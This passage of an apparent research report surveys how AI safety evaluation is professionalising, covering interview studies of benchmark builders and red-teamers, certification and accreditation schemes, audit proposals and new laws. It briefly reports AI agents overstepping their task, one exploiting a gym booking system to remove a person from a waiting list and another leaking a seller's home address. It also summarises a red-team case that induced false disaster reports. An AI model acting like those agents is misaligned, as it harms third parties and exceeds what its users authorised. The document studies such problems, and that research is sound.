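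Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, more than chance would produce. However, 51% of these authors had keywords from both fields across their papers, so the size of the divide depends heavily on how one classifies them.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics research are fragile, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration comes from a few well-connected researchers who would be central however authors were labeled.

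In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One of the researchers read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: opaque models, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, models that fail on unfamiliar data, and malicious use.

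AI ethics and AI safety researchers often approach a shared problem differently. Ethics researchers worry that a poor benchmark will hide unfair outcomes, while safety researchers worry that it will miss misuse or a loss of control. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, a method almost absent from the safety papers, and they study AI's effects on labour and the environment in much more detail. Developers reported least on these last two topics in late 2025, which gives some support to the idea that people in AI safety treat certain harms as another field's responsibility.

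The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected papers biases their evidence. They classified everything published at two ethics conferences as ethics, and drew most of the safety papers from a list of laboratories and researchers. A study of biased hiring software published at one of those conferences therefore counts as ethics, even if its author would call it safety.

They also found that the language of the two sets of papers has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. If this reflects a change in subject matter, it counts against the claim that AI safety is narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the similarity may partly reflect researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

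### What publication counts miss

Companies don't publish everything they test. The employee who said that their company considers bias but downplays it was describing work that outsiders may never see. This fits the prediction, drawn from Porter's history, that internal discussion of a model will cover more than the public report. A fall in reporting may therefore be larger than any fall in testing. Some results also appear late. OpenAI's first fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after its release, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt it at launch.

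The literature maps omit a different part of the field. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and industry reports, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, although safety researchers do much of their arguing online. Evaluators often publish in these places, so conference papers are a poor guide to what the occupation does. Simple counts also give every item equal weight, so in the review of benchmarks, a test that every large company runs counts the same as one that nobody has used since its release.

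Researchers also have to choose their categories before they can count publications. Reuel and colleagues limited their seven topics to model properties that a developer can assess before anyone uses the model. They deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of power, which depend on how people use the model. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven. If nobody has named a harm, a count of publications can't show that evaluators have missed it. Finding such harms would mean starting with complaints, incident reports and court cases, then checking whether anyone has a test for the harms they describe.

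## What evaluators say in interviews and field studies

Published evaluations don't show which tests companies keep private, or why someone chose one test over another. Interviews can fill in some of this. For example, company employees told Reuel and colleagues why certain topics were missing from their companies' reports.

Researchers who interview evaluators usually recruit them through personal contacts and social media, and mostly have to take whoever agrees to talk. Confidentiality agreements keep some employees quiet, and people with a grievance or a strong interest in the subject may be more likely to volunteer. These studies are therefore good evidence that something happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

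### Benchmark makers who don't use benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, each for about an hour, between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university. Their topics included mental health, bias, toxic language and human well-being.

The five evaluators thought that safety benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs this way. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it. Even the two who had tailored or piloted benchmarks with clients knew little about wider use.

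Those in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions. They relied on internal red teaming, records of what users typed, and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, and they kept changing their internal tests as new problems appeared. Only one of the five regularly updated his published benchmark. He gave each dataset an expected expiry date because he assumed that AI companies would train on any prompt he made public. The others said they had no plans to update theirs, either because of the cost or because they saw no reason to. The man who had heard nothing about his benchmark's use had originally intended to maintain it.

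Safety is also hard to label. The academic, who worked on mental health, held group training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He saw their disagreement as a problem to solve, but another interviewee thought a benchmark should record such differences, since stereotypes vary between countries. Li and colleagues note that benchmark makers often exclude borderline items on which labellers disagree. This produces the skew that critics describe on a small scale, because the most contested harms are the most likely to be left out of the test.

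Two of the five doubted that published benchmarks meant much. One saw them as part of companies' public relations, with no clear consequence for a bad score. The other worried that they give developers a false sense of safety.

The five participants came from the researchers' own networks, so they can't represent the whole occupation. The recruitment notice gave misinformation and hate speech as its examples of unsafe behaviour, and none of the five specialised in weapons or hacking. People who test for those risks at the UK institute report to developers directly, so they may hear much more about what happens to their results.

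### Scores for comparison, other evidence for decisions

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues had already found a similar pattern among benchmark users in *More than Marketing?* (2024). In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight in product development, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, a higher score was usually enough to count as progress, and one said that nobody would publish a paper that didn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy work wanted more evidence. One software developer said they had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a model on a benchmark.

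Bad scores mattered more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A research scientist described colleagues working late to replace a model after disappointing scores shortly before its release. Benchmarks seem to influence some releases, mainly by stopping or delaying weak models.

A research scientist built safety benchmarks for his company. He couldn't use public ones, because the company's own policy defined what was safe. An interviewee in policy said benchmarks could show which of two models was riskier, but not how risky either was, because people don't use models the way benchmarks test them.

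These accounts count against the strongest version of the thesis, in which "safe" comes to mean "passed its evaluations". The people who work most closely with benchmarks don't seem to equate the two. But customers, journalists and legislators can't read a company's user logs. They see its published scores, which can give it a reputation for safety even if its staff base their decisions on other evidence. The public definition of safety could therefore narrow while companies' daily safety work stays broad, as Porter's history would lead us to expect.

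Companies rarely publish their internal work, so it is hard to say how broad it is. Red teaming and user logs are also forms of measurement, and they have their own gaps. A chat log can show that a model encouraged a user's delusions, but not that her employer later replaced her with the same model, or what the developer paid the people who labelled its data.

Benchmarks may also have more influence on research than on releases. A PhD student who worked on medical benchmarks told Hardy and colleagues that a public dataset draws technical people to a problem. If so, harms without datasets will attract fewer researchers, even if no company uses the benchmarks to make decisions. This would skew research towards measurable problems, but in universities as much as among professional evaluators.

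### Red teams with little authority

The interviewees in industry valued internal red teaming, but red teams don't always have the freedom to report what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

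Red teaming usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw was expensive. One team tested an AI weather-forecasting system and got it to produce false disaster reports. Managers were pleased at first and thought the reports might work as social-media promotion. Then the team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the system with data, a flaw in its basic design that the defenders couldn't repair. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

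The job advertisements for red-teamers didn't mention challenging a decision to build or release a model. These stories suggest one reason is that developers can patch a jailbreak, whereas a flaw in the design could delay the launch and reflect badly on the people who approved the project.

Some interviewees tested only for what the authorities had specified. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social-media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

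In these cases, regulation made the testing narrow, and the evaluators had very little professional power. Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected regulation to encourage an assurance profession, but these rules had mainly produced checklists. The weather-forecasting case also supports the argument for giving evaluators legal protection, because a protected tester could have refused to stop. But China's controls on online speech are unusually detailed, so keyword lists may be less common elsewhere.

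The red-teamers rarely used research on the product's intended users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the red-teamers gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to the customers of a single shopping platform. A team building an AI therapy product did learn from users. Psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires that work well in a clinic, but people found them confusing or unsatisfactory when they came from a chatbot, a problem that a list of forbidden words would not have revealed.

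Employers often gave red teaming to people with little influence. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One of the two women interviewed said that managers had gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography because men had complained about the work or left, and the managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is largely one person's account of one company, and the study also includes university researchers who chose their own projects. American companies that advertise for experienced red-teamers may treat them better. But interns seem unlikely to persuade an organisation to define safety more broadly.

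### The strain of the work

Red-teamers resemble social-media content moderators, who remove violent, hateful or sexual posts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research essay that presents no new data, develops this comparison and notes that both groups look for very similar harms, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, terrorism and child abuse. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the technology industry's name for teams that handle abuse on its platforms.

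If AI companies took their list of harms from content moderation, part of that list is older than the occupation of AI evaluation. Recruits' backgrounds would then explain some of what evaluators test for. But the two jobs could also cover similar harms because both deal with things people are known to type into computers.

Some red-teamers are salaried employees, some volunteer at hacker conferences, and some are paid by the task. In an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Someone paid by the task can report a harmful answer but has little opportunity to suggest that the company is looking for the wrong harms. Full-time staff have more opportunity, though Gillespie and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public.

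The work can also be distressing. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call it "interactional labor". A red-teamer plays a malicious person, imagines the harm that person might do, gets the model to help, records the result and starts again. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have made, red-teamers help create the disturbing material, for example by adopting the language of white supremacists.

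Pendse and colleagues cite other people's interviews, in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though the effect was weaker when the character communicated only by text. By contrast, participants in a red-teaming study at Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. It's therefore unclear how common the problems are, or how much they depend on the subject matter and the employer.

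Distress could narrow evaluation if people left before they had enough experience to design better tests, or if employers automated the most distressing tasks and tested only for harms that software could recognise. Neither study followed red-teamers for long enough to find out. Current tools may not be good enough to automate those tasks. Of 15 people Ren and colleagues asked, 11 had high hopes for automated red teaming but didn't rely on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

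### Why safety researchers seldom study people

Many of the harms that benchmarks miss involve people's reactions to AI over time. The obvious way to investigate these harms is to study people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why AI safety and ethics researchers don't do this more. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They defined "human research" as collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork, so reusing an existing dataset didn't count.

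Researchers from different disciplines said they wanted to study people more than they did, especially in real settings instead of laboratories.

The survey then asked respondents to rate how useful various methods would be for each of four risks, among them the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Researchers who study AI in its social setting rated human methods 0.74 points higher than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. The estimated preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for current ones. If these effects simply add up, technical researchers would favour human methods by 0.42 points for a serious current risk but only 0.09 for a serious future one. The weaker preference for future risks is partly reasonable, because researchers can't interview people about harm that hasn't happened yet.

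The greatest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average, lack of funding 2.3, and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a roughly $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Researchers at companies and non-profits may also have no ethics committee to approve such work.

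Some of the obstacles were social. One PhD student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to include human research but make the thesis look like ordinary AI work. Another researcher wanted to be recognized as a theorist and feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research. Technical researchers were also less certain about how to do human research than researchers who study AI's social setting.

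Interviewees also raised scientific objections. They said that some existing experiments were badly controlled or didn't answer their research questions, and that companies update their models so often that a slow study can't always keep up. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", or including participants only to make a study look rigorous.

Uplift trials therefore seem less of a departure than they did at first. Bo and colleagues argue that technical researchers like these trials because they still produce a single numerical effect under controlled conditions, even though they involve people. A trial can show that novices do better with a chatbot's help without showing how they decided which of its answers to trust.

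This is fairly good evidence that cheap, quick measurements crowd out slower research. It's weak evidence that professionalization is responsible, since 70.9% of the survey respondents worked in academia and many weren't evaluators. Costs, training and supervisors' tastes are enough to explain the pattern without job titles or certificates. The survey may also understate resistance to human research, because all of its designers had done such research and people who see no value in it were probably less inclined to respond.

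### Whether the boundaries came before the jobs

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the field of AI safety formed. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In a summary on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they identify four places where the community's culture developed: career advice and online forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

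These activities reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, comes across *Superintelligence* and online debates about humanity's future, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in her spare time. Meanwhile, forecasters estimate when dangerous systems will arrive, and funders offer prizes for work on questions they consider important. The student can learn what counts as AI safety from these activities without anyone issuing an official definition.

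Funding helped these ideas spread. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The exchange went bankrupt the same year and the fund closed, but the community survived. By then its members were working in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community to the early 2000s, long before evaluation jobs became common around 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the underlying fear to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that capable machines might come to dominate people. Professional evaluators therefore can't have caused the focus on catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that many researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, a restriction that evaluators largely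 inherited.

A preference for measurable work is harder to trace to the early community, which spent much of its time on machines that nobody could test. Evaluators may have accepted that community's list of dangers and then concentrated on the ones they could design tests for. But the preference may also have earlier roots, because the community used forecasts and prizes, which reward answers that someone can score or judge, before it had many evaluators.

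Ahmed and colleagues wrote as critics, in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue argues that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other groups that work on AI's harms, so their study can't show whether those groups had a more diverse culture.

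Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, mainly of the small circle of people who fund, conduct and discuss safety research. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. METR, whose founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Critics quoted in the article worry that researchers in such a close group will overinterpret signs of dangerous behaviour and repeat work that academics have already done.

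People inside the field have a reasonable defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring people he knows saves him from vetting strangers. Online forums can provide detailed criticism within days, while some academic reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. Academics are also partly to blame for the field's isolation, since most of them dismissed worries about advanced AI as fringe until recently. A reader who replied to Transformer agreed with the criticism and added that the field communicates badly with the public even when it tries.

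The need for speed is a good reason to publish before peer review, but a weaker reason not to ask outsiders for criticism afterwards, particularly when evaluators' results inform decisions about a model's release. Still, insularity doesn't necessarily push people towards evaluation, since a close-knit group can spread almost any research preference. Transformer's main example of a fashion within the field is interpretability, whose popularity one critic attributes to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers.

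The Chinese red-teamers are a rough comparison group because they do similar work without obvious ties to this community. They tested for banned words, religious and racial bias, harm to schoolchildren, and problems with shopping and therapy apps. None of them mentions human extinction in the published interviews. Their country, regulators and products were also different, so we can't isolate the community's influence from this comparison. But it suggests that red-teamers can have different ideas of what AI safety is, and that much depends on who hires them.

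## Codes, certificates and laws that define an evaluator

Until recently, employers alone decided what an evaluator needed to know. In 2025 and 2026, governments, standards bodies and non-profits began to write their own definitions. Some of their schemes recognise individuals, others firms, and a few laws require a particular test or audit.

Certification recognises that a person, product or process meets set criteria, while accreditation recognises that an organisation is competent to test or certify. The public understands neither term well. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they can go on the market.

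### What practitioners think an evaluator should know

Groves and colleagues, of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI assurance requires technical knowledge (especially data science and statistics), an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They thought few people would ever have all three in depth, so they preferred teams of specialists to individual generalists.

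They agreed much less about how to apply these skills. Some, particularly those with experience in fields such as financial services, said "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning and people shouldn't use it loosely. Others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. The skills needed also depend on the system. Auditors have fairly settled methods for testing a hiring algorithm for bias, but one practitioner described the methods for testing AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

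One auditor told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." The researchers give the example of a sociologist who knows how discrimination works in housing markets and could therefore design better fairness tests for a system that allocates homes. If certifiers adopted this view, their entry requirements would be broader than ARENA's, which begin with a coding test.

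Most of the interviewees' worries concerned standards. They wanted common standards so that clients could compare results and auditors could show that their findings weren't arbitrary. But they complained that some existing standards work as checklists, giving a company credit for doing an impact assessment even if the assessment is useless. Many criticised ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations. One auditor said a company could satisfy some of its criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. Some interviewees thought even imperfect standards would give the field momentum, while others feared they would turn assurance into symbolic compliance.

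Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation. However, experienced people have little reason to get a certificate, so having one could mark someone as a beginner. A certificate could also go out of date quickly.

The interviewees' support for certificates is weak evidence that the field needs them. The interviewees Groves and colleagues thank by name include the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify auditors, and several interviewees suggested that their own organisation should set the standards or do the certifying. The interviewees' complaints about checklists are more persuasive, because people who sell compliance services have little to gain from saying that compliance can be meaningless.

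### The UK prepares a profession

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, or accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two.

The officials' objections to certifying processes resemble the critics' objections to narrow testing. Best practice is still developing, so certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to change the method later. They also noted that assurance firms often combine several processes to suit a client. They recommended auditing as a possible starting point for professional certificates because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

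The roadmap estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK. Most of them probably don't test frontier models, since assurance also includes governance advice, bias audits and software tools. Certificates for these workers already existed, but officials found their quality hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

In June 2026 the government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. It has five workstreams, each with something to produce in its first year:

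- **Skills and competencies:** a framework setting out what practitioners need to know.
- **Ethics and registration:** a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it.
- **Information access:** a statement of what assurers need to see for different kinds of work.
- **Data standards and international interoperability:** recommendations on data standards and on how the UK's framework should fit with those of other countries.
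- **Building the profession:** recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition, including the choice between certification and registration.

techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September meeting of the industry, describes work on the code, the skills framework and information access as under way. At that point the UK still had no agreed competency framework for assurance and no professional body to uphold one. The country's best-developed plan for defining an evaluator had therefore not yet excluded anybody.

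The consortium's membership suggests how the definition might turn out. The founding members are BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. Most of the organisations specialise in standards, quality or measurement. No AI developer or specialist tester of frontier models is a founding member, although the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group.

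These organisations may well favour what they can measure. The National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, and techUK argues that assurance claims are hard to compare without common benchmarks and metrics. But BCS defines AI assurance as covering how an organisation designs, deploys, governs and monitors a system over its whole life, whereas most of the benchmarks and red-team exercises in earlier sections test only what a model does.

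### Singapore accredits testing firms

On 14 October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched an accreditation programme for firms that test AI applications, one of the routes the UK had postponed. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the first five firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

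According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, assessors compare a firm's testing service with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models, and check the firm's track record, finances, capacity and declared scope of business. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers specific testing competencies, so an accredited firm isn't necessarily qualified to test every kind of AI system.

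The foundation warns clients that the assessments cover a defined set of risks. The assessments leave out emergent risks, differences in how clients deploy a system, and risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. Some of the harms that worry Singapore's officials come from these excluded risks. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive described an AI agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone from a waiting list, and another that gave a seller's home address to a buyer. Each agent was acting through a service that other people also used.

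IMDA released a separate guide to testing agents on the same day. It advises testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, not just the final result, and to keep monitoring and retesting. If the foundation began to accredit firms for this kind of testing, the programme would broaden without changing its basic design.

Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as a standard for benchmarking and red teaming. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the accredited firms' customers as companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their products. Under such a standard, a firm could follow the recognised method without studying users or examining complaints. This is some of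 the clearest evidence that formal rules could fix a narrow set of methods in place, although the standard was only a proposal in April 2026.

Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, reports that a revised international statement of safety research priorities, drawn up in Singapore, would make "societal resilience" one of its four main areas. Singapore's government can therefore support a broad idea of AI safety while accrediting firms for a narrower service.

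### Neighbouring occupations extend their certificates

Established occupations are also adding AI to credentials they already offer. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, now accredits firms for security testing of AI. *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, explains that applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (simulated attacks on computer systems) or apply for both together. This favours firms with a background in security. But CREST's standard covers an AI product's data sources, memory, tools and connected systems as well as the model, so in this case drawing on an older occupation widens the scope of testing.

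The software-testing body ISTQB offers individual testers a certificate called CT-AI, and has revised the syllabus to give clearer guidance on machine learning and generative AI. UKAS has accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Groves and colleagues' interviewees criticised. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation under a private scheme to audit AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard, and was still undergoing an observed audit when it announced the accreditation.

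No single group controls who may call themselves an AI evaluator, so security testers, software testers and accountants can each present the work as an extension of their own, as Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict. Their competition makes it less likely, at least for now, that one narrow syllabus will define the whole occupation.

### When a law chooses the number

New York City's Local Law 144, the rule on bias audits of hiring tools, shows how a law can narrow an audit. According to Groves and colleagues, it specifies the impact ratio, a measure from US civil rights law. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under a traditional rule of thumb in US employment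 law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 40 in each group would do it well. The table compares four imaginary tools.

| Tool | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Suitable applicants selected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 50, including all 40 suitable applicants | 30, all suitable | 0.6 | 70 |
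| Selects at random | About 40 | About 40 | About 1 | About 32 |
| Judges A well and B badly | 40, all suitable | 40, none suitable | 1 | 40 |
| Judges both groups well | 40, all suitable | 40, all suitable | 1 | 80 |

The ratio shows a problem with the first tool, which rejects ten suitable people from group B and accepts ten unsuitable people from group A. But the random tool gets a much better ratio even though it is useless for choosing staff. The third tool rejects every suitable applicant from group B and still gets a perfect 1. An auditor would need to know how accurate each tool is for each group to distinguish the third tool from the fourth.

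Accuracy is much harder to measure because employers have records of whom they selected but rarely learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The law therefore favours a number auditors can calculate over more useful information that is hard to get. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees objected that the metric "does not account for a system's overall accuracy", and many considered the law's approach an inadequate proxy for the risks. Others thought it was still worth having because it made audits more normal.

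An auditor can measure more than the law requires, but a client who wants only to comply has no reason to pay for the extra measurements. This skew comes from regulation, and a stronger profession might even reduce it if its standards required auditors to report accuracy alongside the impact ratio.

### The case for auditing whole companies

The best argument that formal standards could widen evaluation comes from AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors test leading AI companies' models and also examine the companies as organisations.

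Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part of a system and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, if a company used a powerful model internally without releasing it, tests of its public products would miss the danger. They want auditors to look at internal uses of AI, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. The auditors would read governance records and interview staff, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

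The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The last would have auditors look well beyond weapons and hacking. None of the four obviously includes environmental impact or the pay of people who label data, two of the topics that developers report on least.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more confidential information and a fuller view of the organisation. Levels 3 and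 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that this level would provide "treaty-grade" assurance.

The proposal also includes an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A separate body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the United States, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as an unusually action-oriented think tank. It doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. The oversight body is still being planned, and MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* page lists work on it as a possible project for research fellows.

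AVERI's first pilot was much narrower than its plan. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how, in summer 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from an existing safety benchmark. Google didn't want to reveal the model's inner workings, and AVERI didn't want to reveal its prompts, so they encrypted the model and the prompts and put them in a protected computing environment that would run only code both had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report and published no score.

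The pilot addressed a real obstacle to independent testing, although AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services helped verify the environment. The evaluation tested a model on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Auditing a company's decisions is harder to organise, and one pilot is too little evidence to conclude that AVERI will test only models.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed another expansion of evaluators' work in July 2026. It wants outsiders to assess how a company trains a model as well as the finished product. According to MINT Research, these assessors would test intermediate versions, examine training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo says its field must now explain why existing evaluations "are not sufficient". Its argument could be correct, but Apollo also intends to carry out the new assessments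 itself, so the proposal would expand its own role, as Gieryn's account of boundary-work predicts.

### What new laws ask of outside evaluators

An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026, SB 315, makes a version of company-wide auditing compulsory. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent audits every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for checking conflicts of interest. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require independent audits.

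Each company must publish a safety framework for the auditors to check. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's own use of its models, so the auditors will look at much more than a model's answers. However, the framework concerns only catastrophic risks, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as mass casualties or property damage to which a model contributes by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks or escaping its developer's control. That definition excludes biased decisions and harm to an individual user's mental health.

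The auditors will check whether each company has followed its own framework. Vague promises could be easier to keep, and an auditor might confirm perfect compliance with a weak plan. Power described this problem in *The Audit Society*. The first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows how demanding they will be.

MINT Research, citing AVERI, reports that companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. This requirement gives evaluators a commercial reason to want formal recognition as "qualified".

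Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought auditors mainly needed access to people, because a million documents could be no more useful than none. He also argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards warned that auditors who worked alongside a company's staff would come to share its culture.

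Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the study of 15 practitioners, also thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Several of the people trying to shape the profession therefore reject the idea that safety means passing an evaluation. They disagree about whether outsiders can examine a company closely without becoming dependent on it.

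### What official names show

Governments have renamed their evaluation bodies as well as changing the rules. In June 2025, a few months after the UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links such bodies, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Singapore has kept the name AI Safety Institute.

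Dropping "safety" from the network's name described its technical work more accurately and left the broader term for others to use. The change doesn't prove that measurement has taken over AI safety, because officials who believed that passing tests was all there was to safety could have kept the old name. The UK institute's new name is better evidence of a narrower purpose, because "security" suggests deliberate threats more than accidents or social harm. But the institute has continued to hire people to study AI's effects on things like psychological wellbeing.

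Professional credentials can't explain why the UK and US renamed their institutes. Both governments did so before the UK consortium or Singapore's accreditation programme existed, and they had political reasons to avoid a word that had become partisan. The new names may still influence what future evaluators think their job is.

### How far the occupation has progressed

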